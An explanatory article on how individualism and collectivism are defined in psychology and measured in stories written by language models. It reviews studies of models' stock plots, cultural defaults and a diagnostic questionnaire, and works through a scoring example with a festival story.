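# Individualism and collectivism in stories written by language models, and how to measure them

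## Individualism, collectivism and what a cultural default is

Individualism and collectivism are terms from cross-cultural psychology. Individualism puts a person's own goals, choices and traits first, while collectivism gives priority to the group's goals and the roles and obligations that come with membership. Psychologists have scored countries on this difference since 1980, and they later devised scores for individual people. More recently, researchers have applied the terms to stories written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. US companies built most of the leading models, largely from English text, and people all over the world now ask them for fiction. Judging whether that fiction favors the self-directed individual over the group takes some care with the terms, because they come from research on countries and people rather than plots.

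### Where the terms come from

The country scores began with Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who used two surveys of IBM staff, run in 1967 and 1973. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) sets out his definition. In an individualist society, people have loose ties to one another and look after themselves and their immediate families. In a collectivist society, people belong from birth to tight in-groups, often extended families, which protect them in exchange for loyalty.

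Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* warns against two common misreadings. Individualism means that society expects people to make their own choices, and should not be confused with egoism. In a collectivist society, a person "knows one's place" in life, which society fixes, but this is not the same as being close to others. The page compares individualists to atoms flying about in a gas and collectivists to atoms in a crystal. The warning about collectivism matters for fiction, since kindness among villagers does not by itself make a story collectivist. Researchers disagree about what else the term requires.

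Hofstede's questions were about work. A country scored as more individualist when its IBM staff cared about personal time, freedom in how they did the job and challenging tasks, and as more collectivist when they cared about training, good physical conditions and full use of their skills. *National Differences in Individualism-Collectivism* (Alvarez and Duarte, 2024) gives the range of scores as 6 to 91, with Australia at 90 and China at 20. Komisarof and Akaliyski list three objections: few of the questions are about the strength of group ties, the answers are more than fifty years old, and IBM employees were better educated and better off than most of their compatriots. Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede, has since produced new scores from larger and more representative surveys. These correlate with the old ones at 0.75, but Japan (62) and the United States (60), which textbooks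 have long treated as opposites, score about the same.

For individual people the standard refinement comes from Triandis and Gelfand (1998), in *Converging Measurement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*. They start from four attributes: whether people define themselves in personal or collective terms, whose goals take priority, whether relationships rest on exchange or on communal feeling, and whether attitudes or norms do more to steer behavior. They then split each orientation by its view of rank. Horizontal individualists want to do their own thing and care little for status, while vertical individualists want to win. Horizontal collectivists share goals with people they regard as equals and do not submit easily to authority. Vertical collectivists sacrifice their own goals for the group and obey its authorities even when they find the demand distasteful. One test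 item offers a student who is buying clothes four reasons to pick a style:

- it suits the student's unique personality (horizontal individualism);
- it impresses people in social situations (vertical individualism);
- the student's friends wear it (horizontal collectivism);
- the student's parents recommend it (vertical collectivism).

Triandis and Gelfand also treat individualism and collectivism as separate quantities, so one person can score high on both. Earlier work had placed them at opposite ends of one scale, and *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?* names several psychologists who challenged that view in the 1990s. The choice also affects how stories are scored. Suppose a daughter defies her teachers to study medicine, then comes home to run the clinic because the village paid her fees. Her story would score high on both separate scales, but a single scale would place it in the middle,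 along with stories that show neither individualism nor collectivism.

The third source concerns how people see themselves. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) contrasts an independent self with an interdependent one. People with an independent self see themselves as separate from others and understand their behavior through their own thoughts, feelings and abilities. People with an interdependent self see themselves as part of their relationships and adjust to what others seem to think, feel and do. They still have opinions and talents but keep them in check for the sake of the relationship. The paper opens with an American proverb, that the squeaky wheel gets the grease, and a Japanese one, that the nail that sticks out "gets pounded down". It also describes how American parents coax a child to eat by mentioning starving children elsewhere and how lucky the child is, while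 Japanese parents mention the farmer who grew the rice and will feel bad if it goes to waste.

Markus and Kitayama present these as tendencies of whole groups and acknowledge that their American self may fit white, middle-class men best. In *Culture and self*, Matsumoto (1999) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it "severely challenges" the theory as an explanation of national differences. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Beyond East and West Differences* summarizes later research on 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, which also disputed the simple split between West and East. The two selves are still useful for describing characters, and a reader can look for them in a story, even if they describe actual Americans and Japanese poorly.

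### A country, a person and a text

Hofstede held that "cultures are not king-size individuals". A country score summarizes the answers of many respondents, and a personal score adds up the answers of one. A text has no respondent, so a reader or a program scores it by judging what happens in the plot. *From We to Me* (2026), for example, scores stories with 20 diagnostic questions on collectivist orientation, including whether family expectations and communal codes outrank personal preference.

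Most raters would call a Japanese story strongly collectivist if a son in it turns down a place at art school to run his father's noodle shop. Yet Hofstede's original figures put Japan slightly above average for individualism, and Minkov's put it beside the United States. Neither score could have predicted the story, because Hofstede's reflects what IBM staff wanted from a job and Minkov's reflects answers about rules, religion, status and punctuality. A country with a middling average can have both dutiful sons and sons who run away. Japan's score is therefore little help in judging whether a model's Japanese stories are unusually individualist, which requires comparing them with other Japanese stories.

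### Whose answers count as normal

Much of what psychologists know about people comes from studies of a small part of the world, which *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) calls WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The paper cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Americans made up 68% of the subjects. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

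A narrow sample is mainly a problem when its members are atypical. Henrich and colleagues compared results across societies and found that WEIRD subjects were often outliers, on matters from fairness and moral reasoning to visual perception. Even the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, is stronger in some societies than in others. Henrich and colleagues still expect all humans to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers cannot tell which parts are shared while they study mostly one kind of person.

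The same worry applies to a language model if some societies wrote far more of its training text than others. There is some sign of this in questionnaires. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that, when no culture was named, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more like people in the United States than people in any of five other countries.

Comparing models with populations requires human answers from many countries. A common source is the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. It puts a standard questionnaire on subjects such as family, work, religion and politics to a representative sample in each society. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, as WVS Indonesia describes. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. To get an individualism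 score from the survey, a researcher must choose which questions to count. Minkov and a colleague scored 47 countries using three questions, on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are ever justifiable. These may be a fair proxy for freedom from traditional norms, but they are not closely related to a plot about who inherits a shop.

### How a model comes to write a story

A language model learns in two broad phases. In pretraining, it processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict the next fragment. A pretrained model can continue a passage but is poor at following requests. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) excluded the pretrained version of OLMo 3 7B because it could not produce coherent stories. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In three steps, OLMo learned to imitate example answers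 (supervised fine-tuning), to favor answers that had been preferred over alternatives (preference optimization), and to produce output that earned rewards (reinforcement learning). A cultural lean could come from the pretraining text or from the examples and preferences used in post-training.

The prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as a request for a bedtime story. Researchers vary it to see how the output changes. *MAKIEval* (2025) uses prompts for a short text about someone having dinner. One prompt gives no cultural hint, another says which country the person is from, and a third gives the person a name that suggests a culture.

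Reading thousands of outputs is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate text. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of chatbot advice, had Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 score 840 answers from 1 to 5 for individualism and collectivism. The two models' scores correlated at 0.575, so either set accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Judges can do better on other tasks. When D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 decide which of two stories was closer to a third, it agreed with human readers 81% of the time, compared with 86% among the readers themselves. A judge may also have the same bias it is supposed to detect, so Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, had a person label all 2,520 answers in their study.

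### The cultural default

A cultural default is the orientation that a model's output shows when the prompt asks for none. Wang and Suresh, who study legal and administrative questions, distinguish it from a stereotype, which is tied to an identity named in the prompt. They asked seven models 60 questions on matters such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. A default therefore depends on the prompt and its language as well as the model, so a claim about the default of GPT-5.4, for example, is incomplete without the prompt and language used.

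A chatbot asked an open question about tax can ask which country the user means or answer in general terms, but fiction leaves less room for that. Someone in the story has to want something and either get it or not, so even a prompt that mentions no culture produces a story with some cultural orientation. Defaults seem to show most in free writing. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models treat the norms of English-speaking countries as the standard case. The resulting gap was 21.8, 26.3 and 23.6 percentage points when the models wrote freely, but 7.9, −1.4 and 11.2 when they picked from a list, so a multiple-choice test could miss most of it.

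A default is not always American. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version) complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five named countries and for no country, 20 times each. They then measured how close the no-country metaphors were to each national set. For death, the no-country metaphors were closer to the American set than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian sets. For success, they were closer to the Japanese set than to the American one, and for family there was no significant difference. The study covers one model and a small task, and closeness to American metaphors is not the same as individualism, but the results are a reason to measure a model's default rather than assume it.

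### Lean, sameness and error

Complaints about culture in machine-written stories tend to mix three questions: whether the stories lean in one direction, whether they are all alike, and whether they get a culture wrong. Each question needs its own comparison. To call a lean a fault, we need a benchmark, such as what human writers do with the same prompt or what the reader wanted.

Sameness is how little stories differ from one another. D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, collected human stories for each, and had ten models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write their own. Given a model's story and two candidates, one human and one from a model, their automated measure picked the human story as the closer match 9.2% to 16.8% of the time. Human stories did not resemble each other much either. When the reference was a human story, the measure picked the other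 human story 30.8% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that an earlier study overstated the sameness of model output because it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, though some effect survives their correction. D K and Hatzel avoid this problem by comparing models with people on the same prompt. Their method does not measure whether the stories favor the individual.

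Judging whether a story misrepresents a place requires people who know it. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions of India to mark up 540 stories from six models, and 88% of the stories contained at least one misrepresentation. The categories range from clichés and wrong rituals to errors of grammar and logic, so the figure does not measure values. One reader in an earlier phase objected to khakhra, a Gujarati snack that people usually eat ready-made, appearing as a freshly cooked breakfast. Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem, since the models averaged 76.9% in English and 59.8% in Indian languages on quiz questions based on the errors.

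A model can fail on any one of these counts and pass the other two. Suppose three models each write a hundred stories set in Gujarat. The first gets every dish and festival right and never repeats a plot, but its heroes always overrule their families. The second is also accurate, but it repeats one plot a hundred times, in which a daughter and her parents each give up half of what they wanted. The third varies its plots and divides its endings evenly between self and family, but it gets details wrong, such as serving khakhra hot from the pan when it is usually eaten cold.

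Real output can also have one of these faults without the others. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death in India used the same image, a clay pot that shatters and lets the air inside rejoin the sky. It comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, so the model repeated itself without giving an American answer or making anything up. Its metaphors for freedom with no country named were more than three times as spread out, but they were still closer to the American metaphors than to the Indian ones.

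## The plots that models write by default

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, studied the plots that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes when the prompt specifies little more than a nationality. The plots were much the same across countries. Studies with other prompts have found other stock plots, so part of what looks like a default may come from the prompt.

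### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers wanted to know whether a model trained largely on Anglo-American text could write stories that suit other countries. Between 13 and 19 January 2025, they sent it prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing only the nationality, and collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total. On 25 February they added 50 more from a prompt that named no nationality.

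The odd word "potential" was meant to prevent two problems. In early tests without it, the model often summarized existing novels. In later tests without it, the model usually wrote in the country's language, which would have made the stories harder to compare. Adding it only partly solved the language problem, since most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were still in those languages, while all the Norwegian ones were in English.

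The full set has almost 20 million words, about as many as 200 novels, so Rettberg and Wigers combined word counts with close reading. They concentrated on the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories, sampled many other countries, and asked colleagues to read stories from places they knew. They found that after the first ten stories from a country, the same content kept recurring.

"Heart" was the most frequent word overall, followed by "story", "feel", "spirit", "village", "share" and "voice". Other words varied more from place to place. The American stories had small towns instead of villages, nothing supernatural, and a surprising number of trains. The Palestinian stories used "tree" far more than any others, always for olive trees. They also used "stand" the most, in phrases such as "stand together" and "stand firm", whereas in the Norwegian stories the word mostly described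 where somebody was.

The plots varied much less. In a typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful life in the city and returns to her small hometown. A childhood friend or elderly neighbor tells her about a problem, such as people moving away or a developer wanting to demolish the old buildings. She organizes a community event, the town revives, and she stays on as an artist, writer or community organizer. Sometimes the protagonist is a man, a child or a grandmother, and sometimes a community garden or a reopened train station takes the place of the event. Fourteen of the 50 American stories are titled "The Last Train Home".

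The Norwegian stories add fjords and spirits. A young woman, usually named Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, wanders into the forest near her village and meets its guardian, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She restores the balance by organizing the villagers or by coming to terms with herself. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". In one story for Ghana, the elders are weary and the young care only about smartphones and the city, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances.

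Stories about places affected by war follow much the same pattern. Most of the Israeli stories are about someone with one Jewish and one Arab parent, or about two friends, one Jewish and one Arab, who overcome local hostility with a festival, a shared artwork or stories about their heritage. The Palestinian stories include soldiers and forced removals, but the villagers respond with murals, vigils and olive planting, and words such as "gun" and "kill" never appear.

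The clearest exceptions are Indian stories in which the protagonist wants to leave the village for an education rather than stay and heal it. Many of these protagonists later come back, which returns the story to the usual plot.

Rettberg and Wigers point out that the plot is not typically Norwegian. In the country's best-known folktales, a boy called Askeladden (the Ash Lad) leaves his oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home. The plot is closer to that of American Hallmark movies, which are made-for-television romances, though the model leaves out the love story. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark movies, which found that 40% had a heroine who returned to the small town where she grew up.

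These results have two important gaps. First, Rettberg and Wigers did not count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot. They say "most" of the American and Norwegian ones do, and they base their claim about the rest on samples and word counts. A sample may be enough if each country's stories really do repeat after ten, but a reader cannot tell whether 60% or 95% of the stories follow the plot.

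The second gap is that Rettberg and Wigers's article does not describe the 50 stories they generated without naming a nationality, which were meant to show the "default" story. All the plots they report therefore come from prompts that named one. A request for "a Ghanaian story" could easily mean a story about Ghanaian heritage, and a festival that revives old dances is a reasonable answer. Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that the prompt may have caused the similarity. The 50 stories are in their public dataset under the code XX, so anyone can check whether they are also set in small towns.

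### What other prompts produce

An older experiment suggests that models' preference for tradition, at least, depends on the prompt. In *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked people and models to continue the same two story openings. In one, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, and in the other, a second human falls in love with it. In June 2019, 250 American crowdworkers wrote one story each, and in March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 between them. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

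The GPT stories were very alike, especially those from GPT-3.5. They tended to begin "Once upon a time" in an invented city of the future, where a brilliant scientist builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a person. They usually ended with a moral, such as "love knows no boundaries", and most presented the couple's love as a sign that society was advancing. These characters help everyone move beyond the past, whereas gpt-4o-mini's villagers recover theirs. The creator was a woman in 25% of the models' stories, compared with 10% of the crowdworkers' stories.

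Only the crowdworkers wrote about loneliness, grief, obsession and violence. In one of their stories, a man named Robert stops leaving the house and spends seven years telling an android about his past. When he dies, she calls the fire department, erases her memories of him and shuts down, and nobody else learns anything from what happened. GPT-4's stories were occasionally less predictable. In one, an artificial woman called Ada leaves town to travel the world, but she too eventually comes back, to live among her old companions as friends.

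Stories about immigrants have a different stock ending. Researchers who spent seven months collecting such stories from ChatGPT and Gemini, using four kinds of prompt, kept finding the hero's journey, a plot in which someone leaves home, overcomes trials and emerges transformed. The stories favored happiness, upward mobility and smooth assimilation into American life, and they played down trauma and structural violence. A recurring character was Anya, a young Ukrainian woman who finds joy in the United States by opening a bakery. Anya gets ahead through her own business, a more familiar individualist success than organizing a festival. The immigrant theme came from the prompts, though, as the artificial lovers did.

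Professional writers have also run into defaults in the characters that models write. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind writing app of the same name with 42 experts, including playwrights, screenwriters, producers and academics. The app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study. One writer deliberately gave no hints about the characters and found that they came out "white and middle class". Another used gender-neutral terms and kept getting a white man in his forties. A comedian and playwright from Kazakhstan and the UK asked for a Muslim character, but the model only changed the name to a generic Muslim one. The same writer wanted an older woman to be sassy, like many Central Asian women the writer knew, but the model kept making her bland.

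These complaints are about who appears in the story, but some participants also objected to how Fabula builds a plot. A professor of literature and creative writing contrasted Aristotle's *Poetics*, which stresses cause and effect, with the *Nāṭya Shāstra*, a classical Indian treatise that approaches plot more through emotion. The professor added that European and American stories focus more on characters' inner lives, and South Asian ones more on events. Others worried that non-Western traditions would only decorate a Western plot structure, much as fjords and olive trees decorate the small-town plot.

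This is only partly due to the model. Before Fabula writes a scene, it has Gemini specify what each important character wants, what is at stake and what stands in the way, an approach that Mirowski and colleagues took from acting theory and work on interactive fiction. They also built an automatic rater with 63 guidelines, mostly from writing manuals and textbooks. Under these guidelines, characters should make decisions that drive the plot, and the main character should play an active part in the climax. A tool like this would produce stories about determined individuals even if the model had no such tendency. A protagonist who acts and decides is also standard writing advice, so finding one in a model's story is weak evidence about the model's cultural values.

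### Newer models

More recent models do seem to rely on the protagonist more than human writers do. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, started with 10,272 published short stories and had Gemini 2.5 Flash work out a writing prompt for each. They gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, then had Gemini 3 Flash answer 304 questions about every story, human or machine-written. Its answers agreed well with those of people on a sample of 240 items (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Five of the differences bear on the small-town plot:

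| Feature | Models | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 47% | 27% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 38% | 59% |

The story of the woman who saves her town is similar to the ones the models write. She makes the decisive choice, nothing distracts from her mission, and nobody doubts that she is right. The second row is similar to the Norwegian stories in which the heroine restores the balance by coming to terms with herself.

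However, each prompt in Russell and colleagues' study kept the main characters, setting and thematic direction of a human story, so the study did not test what models write without such guidance. A model that usually sets its stories in small towns, for example, had little chance to do so. The comparison is still useful because people and models worked with similar material, and the models more often wrote stories that the protagonist resolves.

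The models also differed in how they portrayed social life. Gossip and rumor moved the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. GPT-5.4's casts were as large and connected as those of human writers. Gemini's stories stood out for protagonists whose social circles grow. So a heroine can make all the decisions and still have many people around her.

None of this is a score for individualism, because a son who chooses to stay and nurse his father and a son who chooses to leave would both count as resolving the story by choice. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which compares StoryScope's answers with the author's own coding, similarly warns that the questions on perspective do not fully measure what literary theorists mean by narrative voice.

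### One person acts, the town benefits

The small-town plot has both individualist and collectivist elements. One person takes on the problem and organizes the solution, as in an individualist story, but the ending restores a community and its traditions, and the heroine gives up her life in the city to be part of it. Rettberg and Wigers describe the stories as favoring stability over change and do not classify them as individualist or collectivist, so an argument for either label has to rest on the details of the plot.

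Several details support the individualist reading. In the typical American story, the woman decides for herself to stay, and she ends up with work that seems to suit her better than the job she left. In one of the stories called "The Last Train Home", the protagonist restores the abandoned station and runs an old steam train that brings neighboring towns together. By the end, the protagonist can watch the trains come and go with "a sense of peace", so the project rewards the protagonist as well as the towns. The Ghanaian story even reverses the usual line of authority, because the protagonist teaches everyone the dances that we might expect elders to pass on.

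The plots also support a collectivist reading, since the heroine takes on the town's problem rather than one of her own. The American stories associate the big city with self-centered ambition, stress and inauthenticity, which makes leaving it look like a moral improvement. The model's Norwegian heroines are devoted to their villages, whereas the folktale hero Askeladden takes his half of the kingdom and gives no more thought to home. By that standard, gpt-4o-mini's Norwegian stories are less individualist than the folktales, although it might be fairer to compare them with a modern Norwegian novel.

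In some stories the group also does much of the work of solving the problem. One Palestinian story begins with soldiers forcing a village into a refugee camp. Its protagonist, Amina, starts the protests by organizing meetings and rallying the villagers, who paint murals and keep protesting for years while supporters march in cities abroad. Eventually a peace agreement lets them all go home.

Collectivism can depend on who does the work as well as who gains from it. *From We to Me* gives the example of a story marked as collectivist by the phrase "all hands dig", followed by the young, the old, the weak and the strong. A town that rebuilds its station together would fit that description better than one that attends a festival somebody else planned. In the plots that Rettberg and Wigers summarize, the protagonist organizes the effort, and it is often unclear how much everyone else contributes.

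A more basic difficulty is that the plot rarely forces a choice between the person and the group. It is hard to see whose goals take priority unless those goals conflict. The American heroine was already unhappy in the city, and coming home is good for both her and the town, so her decision does not show which she would have put first. Suppose instead that she loved her job, and her parents expected her to give it up and run the family store. Most readers would call the story collectivist if she stayed because she owed it to them, and individualist if she went back to the city.

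The Indian stories come closest to a real conflict, since a protagonist who wants an education has to leave the village to get it. This is as clear a personal goal as any in the plots that Rettberg and Wigers describe, and it appears in stories for India rather than the United States. The protagonist's return to the village could reflect an obligation, if the family needs them, or a preference, if they miss the place. Rettberg and Wigers do not say which reason is more common.

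In the other stock plots, too, individuals get what they want and everyone benefits. GPT's lovers follow their hearts, and society becomes more enlightened as a result. Anya opens the bakery she wants and fits smoothly into her new country. The models may tend to write stories in which personal wishes and the common good agree, rather than stories that favor one over the other. This interpretation is based on published summaries, and counting how often the two conflict in the full stories could prove it wrong.

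It also means that a rater's verdict will depend heavily on which questions the rater asks. The small-town plot will seem collectivist to a rater who asks whether the community ends up stronger, but individualist to one who asks who made the decisions. The typical American version contains very little collectivism if the question is whether anyone had a duty they could not refuse.

No published study appears to have scored a large set of unprompted stories for individualism, or to have repeated the 236-country experiment on a model from 2026. *From We to Me* has a suitable questionnaire but uses it for rewriting existing stories. The small-town study is part of a larger University of Bergen project, *AI Stories*, which investigates whether deeper narrative structures shape what models write. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the plan includes training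 models on particular kinds of narrative and comparing Scandinavian, Australian, and Indian or Nigerian stories. A much quicker first step would be to read the 50 stories with no nationality and note what the protagonist wanted in each, what the community needed, and whether the two ever conflicted.

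## Scoring a story with a questionnaire

Two readers can disagree about the festival plot because they have different questions in mind. A diagnostic questionnaire fixes the questions in advance, so every story gets the same ones and anyone can check which answers produced a score. Patil, Bavikadi and colleagues (2026) built one for *From We to Me*. A language model fills in the questionnaire, which guides a method for rewriting stories to be more individualist or more collectivist.

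### Twenty features, forty questions

The questionnaire covers 20 features of a story, each with one individualist and one collectivist question, which makes 40 in all. For the feature called self-reliance, the individualist question is whether the protagonist overcomes obstacles by being resourceful, and the collectivist question is whether the characters overcome them with communal support. The features fall into seven rough groups, shown here with a paraphrased example from each:

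| Group | Features | Individualist question | Collectivist question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives the plot | 4 | Do the protagonist's own decisions cause the turning points? | Do group decisions or traditions cause them? |
| Goals and credit | 3 | Do personal ambitions come before shared aims? | Do family honor or the community's well-being come first? |
| Character | 4 | Does the story celebrate people for being unique? | Does it celebrate them for filling their roles and following norms? |
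| Conflict | 2 | Is the main conflict about asserting an identity or refusing to conform? | Is it about keeping harmony or living up to a role? |
| Relationships | 2 | Are relationships optional and mutually beneficial? | Do they rest on duty and loyalty? |
| Resolution | 2 | Does the conflict end with someone standing up for their rights? | Does it end in compromise and reconciliation? |
| Morals | 3 | Are autonomy and personal integrity virtues? | Are solidarity and responsibility to the community virtues? |

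Four of the features match the four attributes that Triandis and Gelfand start from. Others are specific to fiction, such as who confronts the antagonist at the climax and where the emotional satisfaction comes from.

Because each orientation has its own set of questions, a story could in principle score high on both, as a person can on Triandis and Gelfand's scales. The wording makes this harder, since 13 of the 20 individualist questions and 16 of the 20 collectivist ones contain a contrast, such as "rather than" or "over". A judge who agrees that the heroine relied on herself rather than on her neighbors can hardly also agree that the neighbors did the work rather than the heroine. The pair of questions about autonomy and solidarity has no such contrast, so a story that praises both can get full marks on both questions.

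Some features also overlap. Separate questions cover who makes the key decisions, who overcomes the obstacles and who appears in the final showdown, so a story with one active protagonist can get three high individualist ratings for much the same thing. Those ratings may reflect standard writing advice as much as culture.

The pair of questions about inequality has a different problem. The individualist question is whether the story accepts inequality as the natural result of achievement, and the collectivist question is whether it favors equality and shared prosperity. But Triandis and Gelfand's vertical collectivists accept rank and obey the group's authorities, so a story that approves of a son deferring to his elders would get a low collectivist rating on this feature.

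### From answers to a score

The judge reads the story and answers each question on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number means more of the orientation being measured. Patil and colleagues normalize these ratings (convert them to a common range) and feed them to the program that decides which features to rewrite. They summarize a story with the median of the 20 answers in a set, which is halfway between the tenth and eleventh answers when sorted by size.

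Unlike an average, the median barely changes when one answer is extreme, and it does not require the step from 1 to 2 to be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

The questionnaire has two sets of questions, but the published results use only one median per story. When Patil and colleagues want to make a story more individualist, they score it on the individualist questions and take a low median to mean it is collectivist. When they want to make a story more collectivist, they do the reverse. This puts the two orientations back at opposite ends of one scale, so a story that would score high on both sets appears to have only the orientation it was scored on.

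### The festival story, scored

Here is a six-sentence version of the small-town plot:

Ruth leaves her job at a city bank and takes the train home to Milford, where the mill has closed. She finds out that the council plans to sell the main street to a developer, and she decides to stop the sale by holding a lantern festival. She pays for it with her savings and paints every poster herself. When the council tries to ban the festival, she goes to the meeting alone and talks them out of it. The whole town turns up, and two families who have not spoken for years hang their lanterns side by side. The developer agrees to repair the mill instead, and the mayor says that Milford is strong when its people stand together.

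The table shows plausible answers to six of the question pairs. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a model.

| Feature | Individualist rating | Collectivist rating |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points: Ruth's decisions, or the group's? | 5 | 1 |
| Obstacles: her own resourcefulness, or communal support? | 4 | 2 |
| Showdown: Ruth alone, or a joint effort? | 4 | 2 |
| Resolution: standing up for rights, or reconciliation? | 2 | 4 |
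| Moral: autonomy, or solidarity? | 2 | 4 |
| Payoff: a personal breakthrough, or restored harmony? | 1 | 5 |

In order, the individualist ratings are 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The median is halfway between 2 and 4, which is 3. The collectivist ratings are the same six numbers, so their median is also 3.

Ruth's story has a strongly individualist plot and a strongly collectivist ending, but its two scores of 3 suggest that it has little of either orientation. None of the 12 ratings is a 3. The individualist ratings average 4.3 for the three plot features and 1.7 for the three ending features, and reporting these averages separately would make the split clear.

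Very different stories can have the same two medians. If a committee planned the festival, the whole town built it, and the story ended with a shy lantern maker discovering her own talent, the two columns would swap and both medians would still be 3. A story in which a festival simply happens would also have two medians of 3 if the judge answered 3 to every question.

Small changes to Ruth's story can also make it score high on both sets. If her neighbors sew the lanterns while she raises the money and deals with the council, the collectivist rating for obstacles might rise from 2 to 4, while the individualist rating stays at 4 because she still does so much herself. If the story also ends by praising both Ruth for trusting her own judgment and the town for standing together, the individualist rating for the moral might rise from 2 to 4, while the collectivist rating stays at 4. Both medians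 would then be 4. A strict reading of "rather than" would rule out high ratings for obstacles on both sets, but a judge that answers the sets separately may still give them.

The scores also depend on which questions are asked. Suppose we add a seventh plot feature, such as whether one character's experiences drive the narrative, and Ruth's story gets a 5 for individualism and a 1 for collectivism on it. The individualist median might then go from 3 to 4 and the collectivist median from 3 to 2, although the story is the same. Anyone who adds or removes questions should therefore check how many cover each part of the story.

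The median can be this sensitive even with 20 answers if they are split between the two ends of the scale. Eleven 5s and nine 1s have a median of 5. Changing two of the 5s to 1s lowers the median to 1, but the average only falls from 3.2 to 2.8. Real ratings are unlikely to be so extreme, but a plot in which one person acts and the town benefits will tend to produce ratings at both ends.

### The stories used to test it

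Patil and colleagues tried their method on 118 human-written stories, 90 labeled individualist and 28 labeled collectivist. They chose the individualist stories largely for their "rags to riches" plots and took them from classic American literature and recent biographies of successful people. The collectivist stories came from African, Asian and Latin American traditions, along with Western works that emphasize relationships or criticize individualism. They say collectivist stories are less common in Western written fiction, which may explain why they found fewer.

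This selection makes the individualist side an easy test. In a rags-to-riches story, someone starts with nothing and succeeds through talent and effort, so it is almost certain to score high on the questions about ambition, recognition and earned success. A judge that scores these stories accurately could still misjudge a detective story or a family drama. The two sets also differ in region and genre, so a judge might tell them apart by recognizing an American success story, without weighing the person against the group.

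The examples in the paper raise doubts about the labels too. One excerpt labeled individualist is from "The Little Match Girl", Hans Christian Andersen's 1845 Danish fairy tale. On New Year's Eve, a poor girl fails to sell any matches and is afraid to go home because her father will beat her. She lights the matches to keep warm, sees visions of a stove, a roast goose and a loving family, and freezes to death. The story follows one character who is alone, but she has no great ambition and achieves no success. Many readers would take it as a criticism of the people who left her there rather than an argument for self-reliance.

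An example labeled collectivist comes from a charity's publicity. Convoy of Hope's *Response Updates* describes the Warrior Women, a farming group in Nicaragua who feared that their corn seeds were bad. The harvest was good, and they shared it with a school feeding program. The label is understandable because the women speak as "we" and help others. But in the version that Patil and colleagues use, the women also say that farming is not just for men and that they now feel empowered to grow their own food. Defying an expected role counts as individualist on the questionnaire. The text is also a report on an aid program, so it is an odd match for a literary tale or a celebrity biography.

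### When the ratings contradict the labels

With GPT-4o as the judge, nine of the 28 stories labeled collectivist scored closer to the individualist end, and six scored neutral. That means 15 of the 28, or 54%, did not get a collectivist rating. Of the 90 stories labeled individualist, only two scored neutral and none scored collectivist.

Overall, the ratings matched the labels for 101 of the 118 stories, or 86%. A judge that called every story individualist would still have matched 76%. Collectivist stories are the harder test, and GPT-4o matched fewer than half of their labels.

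The labels could be wrong. Patil and colleagues seem to have based them largely on where a story came from and what kind of story it was. A tradition that is collectivist on the whole can still include individualist tales, such as those about a clever trickster or a daughter who runs away. If some of the 15 are like that, GPT-4o may have read them correctly.

GPT-4o could also have made mistakes, such as treating any story with a named hero as individualist or missing an obligation that the storyteller expected the audience to know about. For example, a tale may not explain why an eldest son cannot leave, and a judge unfamiliar with the custom could conclude that he stayed because he wanted to.

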